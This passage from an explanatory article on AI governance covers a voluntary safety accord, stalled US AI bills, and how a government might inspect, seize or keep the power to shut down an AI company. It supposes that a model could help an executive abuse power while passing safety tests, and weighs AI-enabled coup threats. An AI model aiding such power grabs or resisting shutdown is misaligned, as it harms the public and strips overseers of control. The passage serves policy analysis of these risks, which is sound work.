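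The accord's listed risks include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. It also calls for companies to monitor alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intended. A model that faithfully helped a chief executive abuse their power might do well on all of these tests.

The accord has no legal force either. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Attempts to pass a law have made little progress. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills from moving quickly in September.

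Senate negotiators were also working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The draft would require AI companies to take reasonable care, but it would also override state AI laws, which could remove some of California's whistleblower protections, depending on the wording. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to set stricter safety rules.

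### Government control

A government can do far more than an auditor. It can inspect a company, question its staff under oath, cut off its supply of chips or, in an extreme case, take it over. It can do some of this without new AI laws. For example, Florida has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

Taking over a whole company would be much harder in the United States. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the price of its share offering, about a fifth of what the federal government spends in a year, and a company that owned a superintelligence would presumably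 cost more.

State ownership also wouldn't solve the original problem. Governments, too, depend on many people who can refuse orders, including soldiers, police officers and tax officials. A president who controlled a superintelligence might need fewer of them and, unlike the head of a company, would already command an army. Elections, courts and a free press provide checks that a private company lacks, but they work slowly and can't check a programme that is kept secret. The three dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore apply to a national project as much as to a company, possibly with worse consequences.

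A government could instead leave the company in private hands and keep the power to shut it down. Even a company with ten employees and a million copies of its AI would need enormous data centres, electricity and a steady supply of new chips. The people who provide these work for other organisations and can refuse to cooperate, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. This kind of control works best before hospitals, banks and the army depend on the AI. After that, switching it off might do so much damage that the government wouldn't dare.
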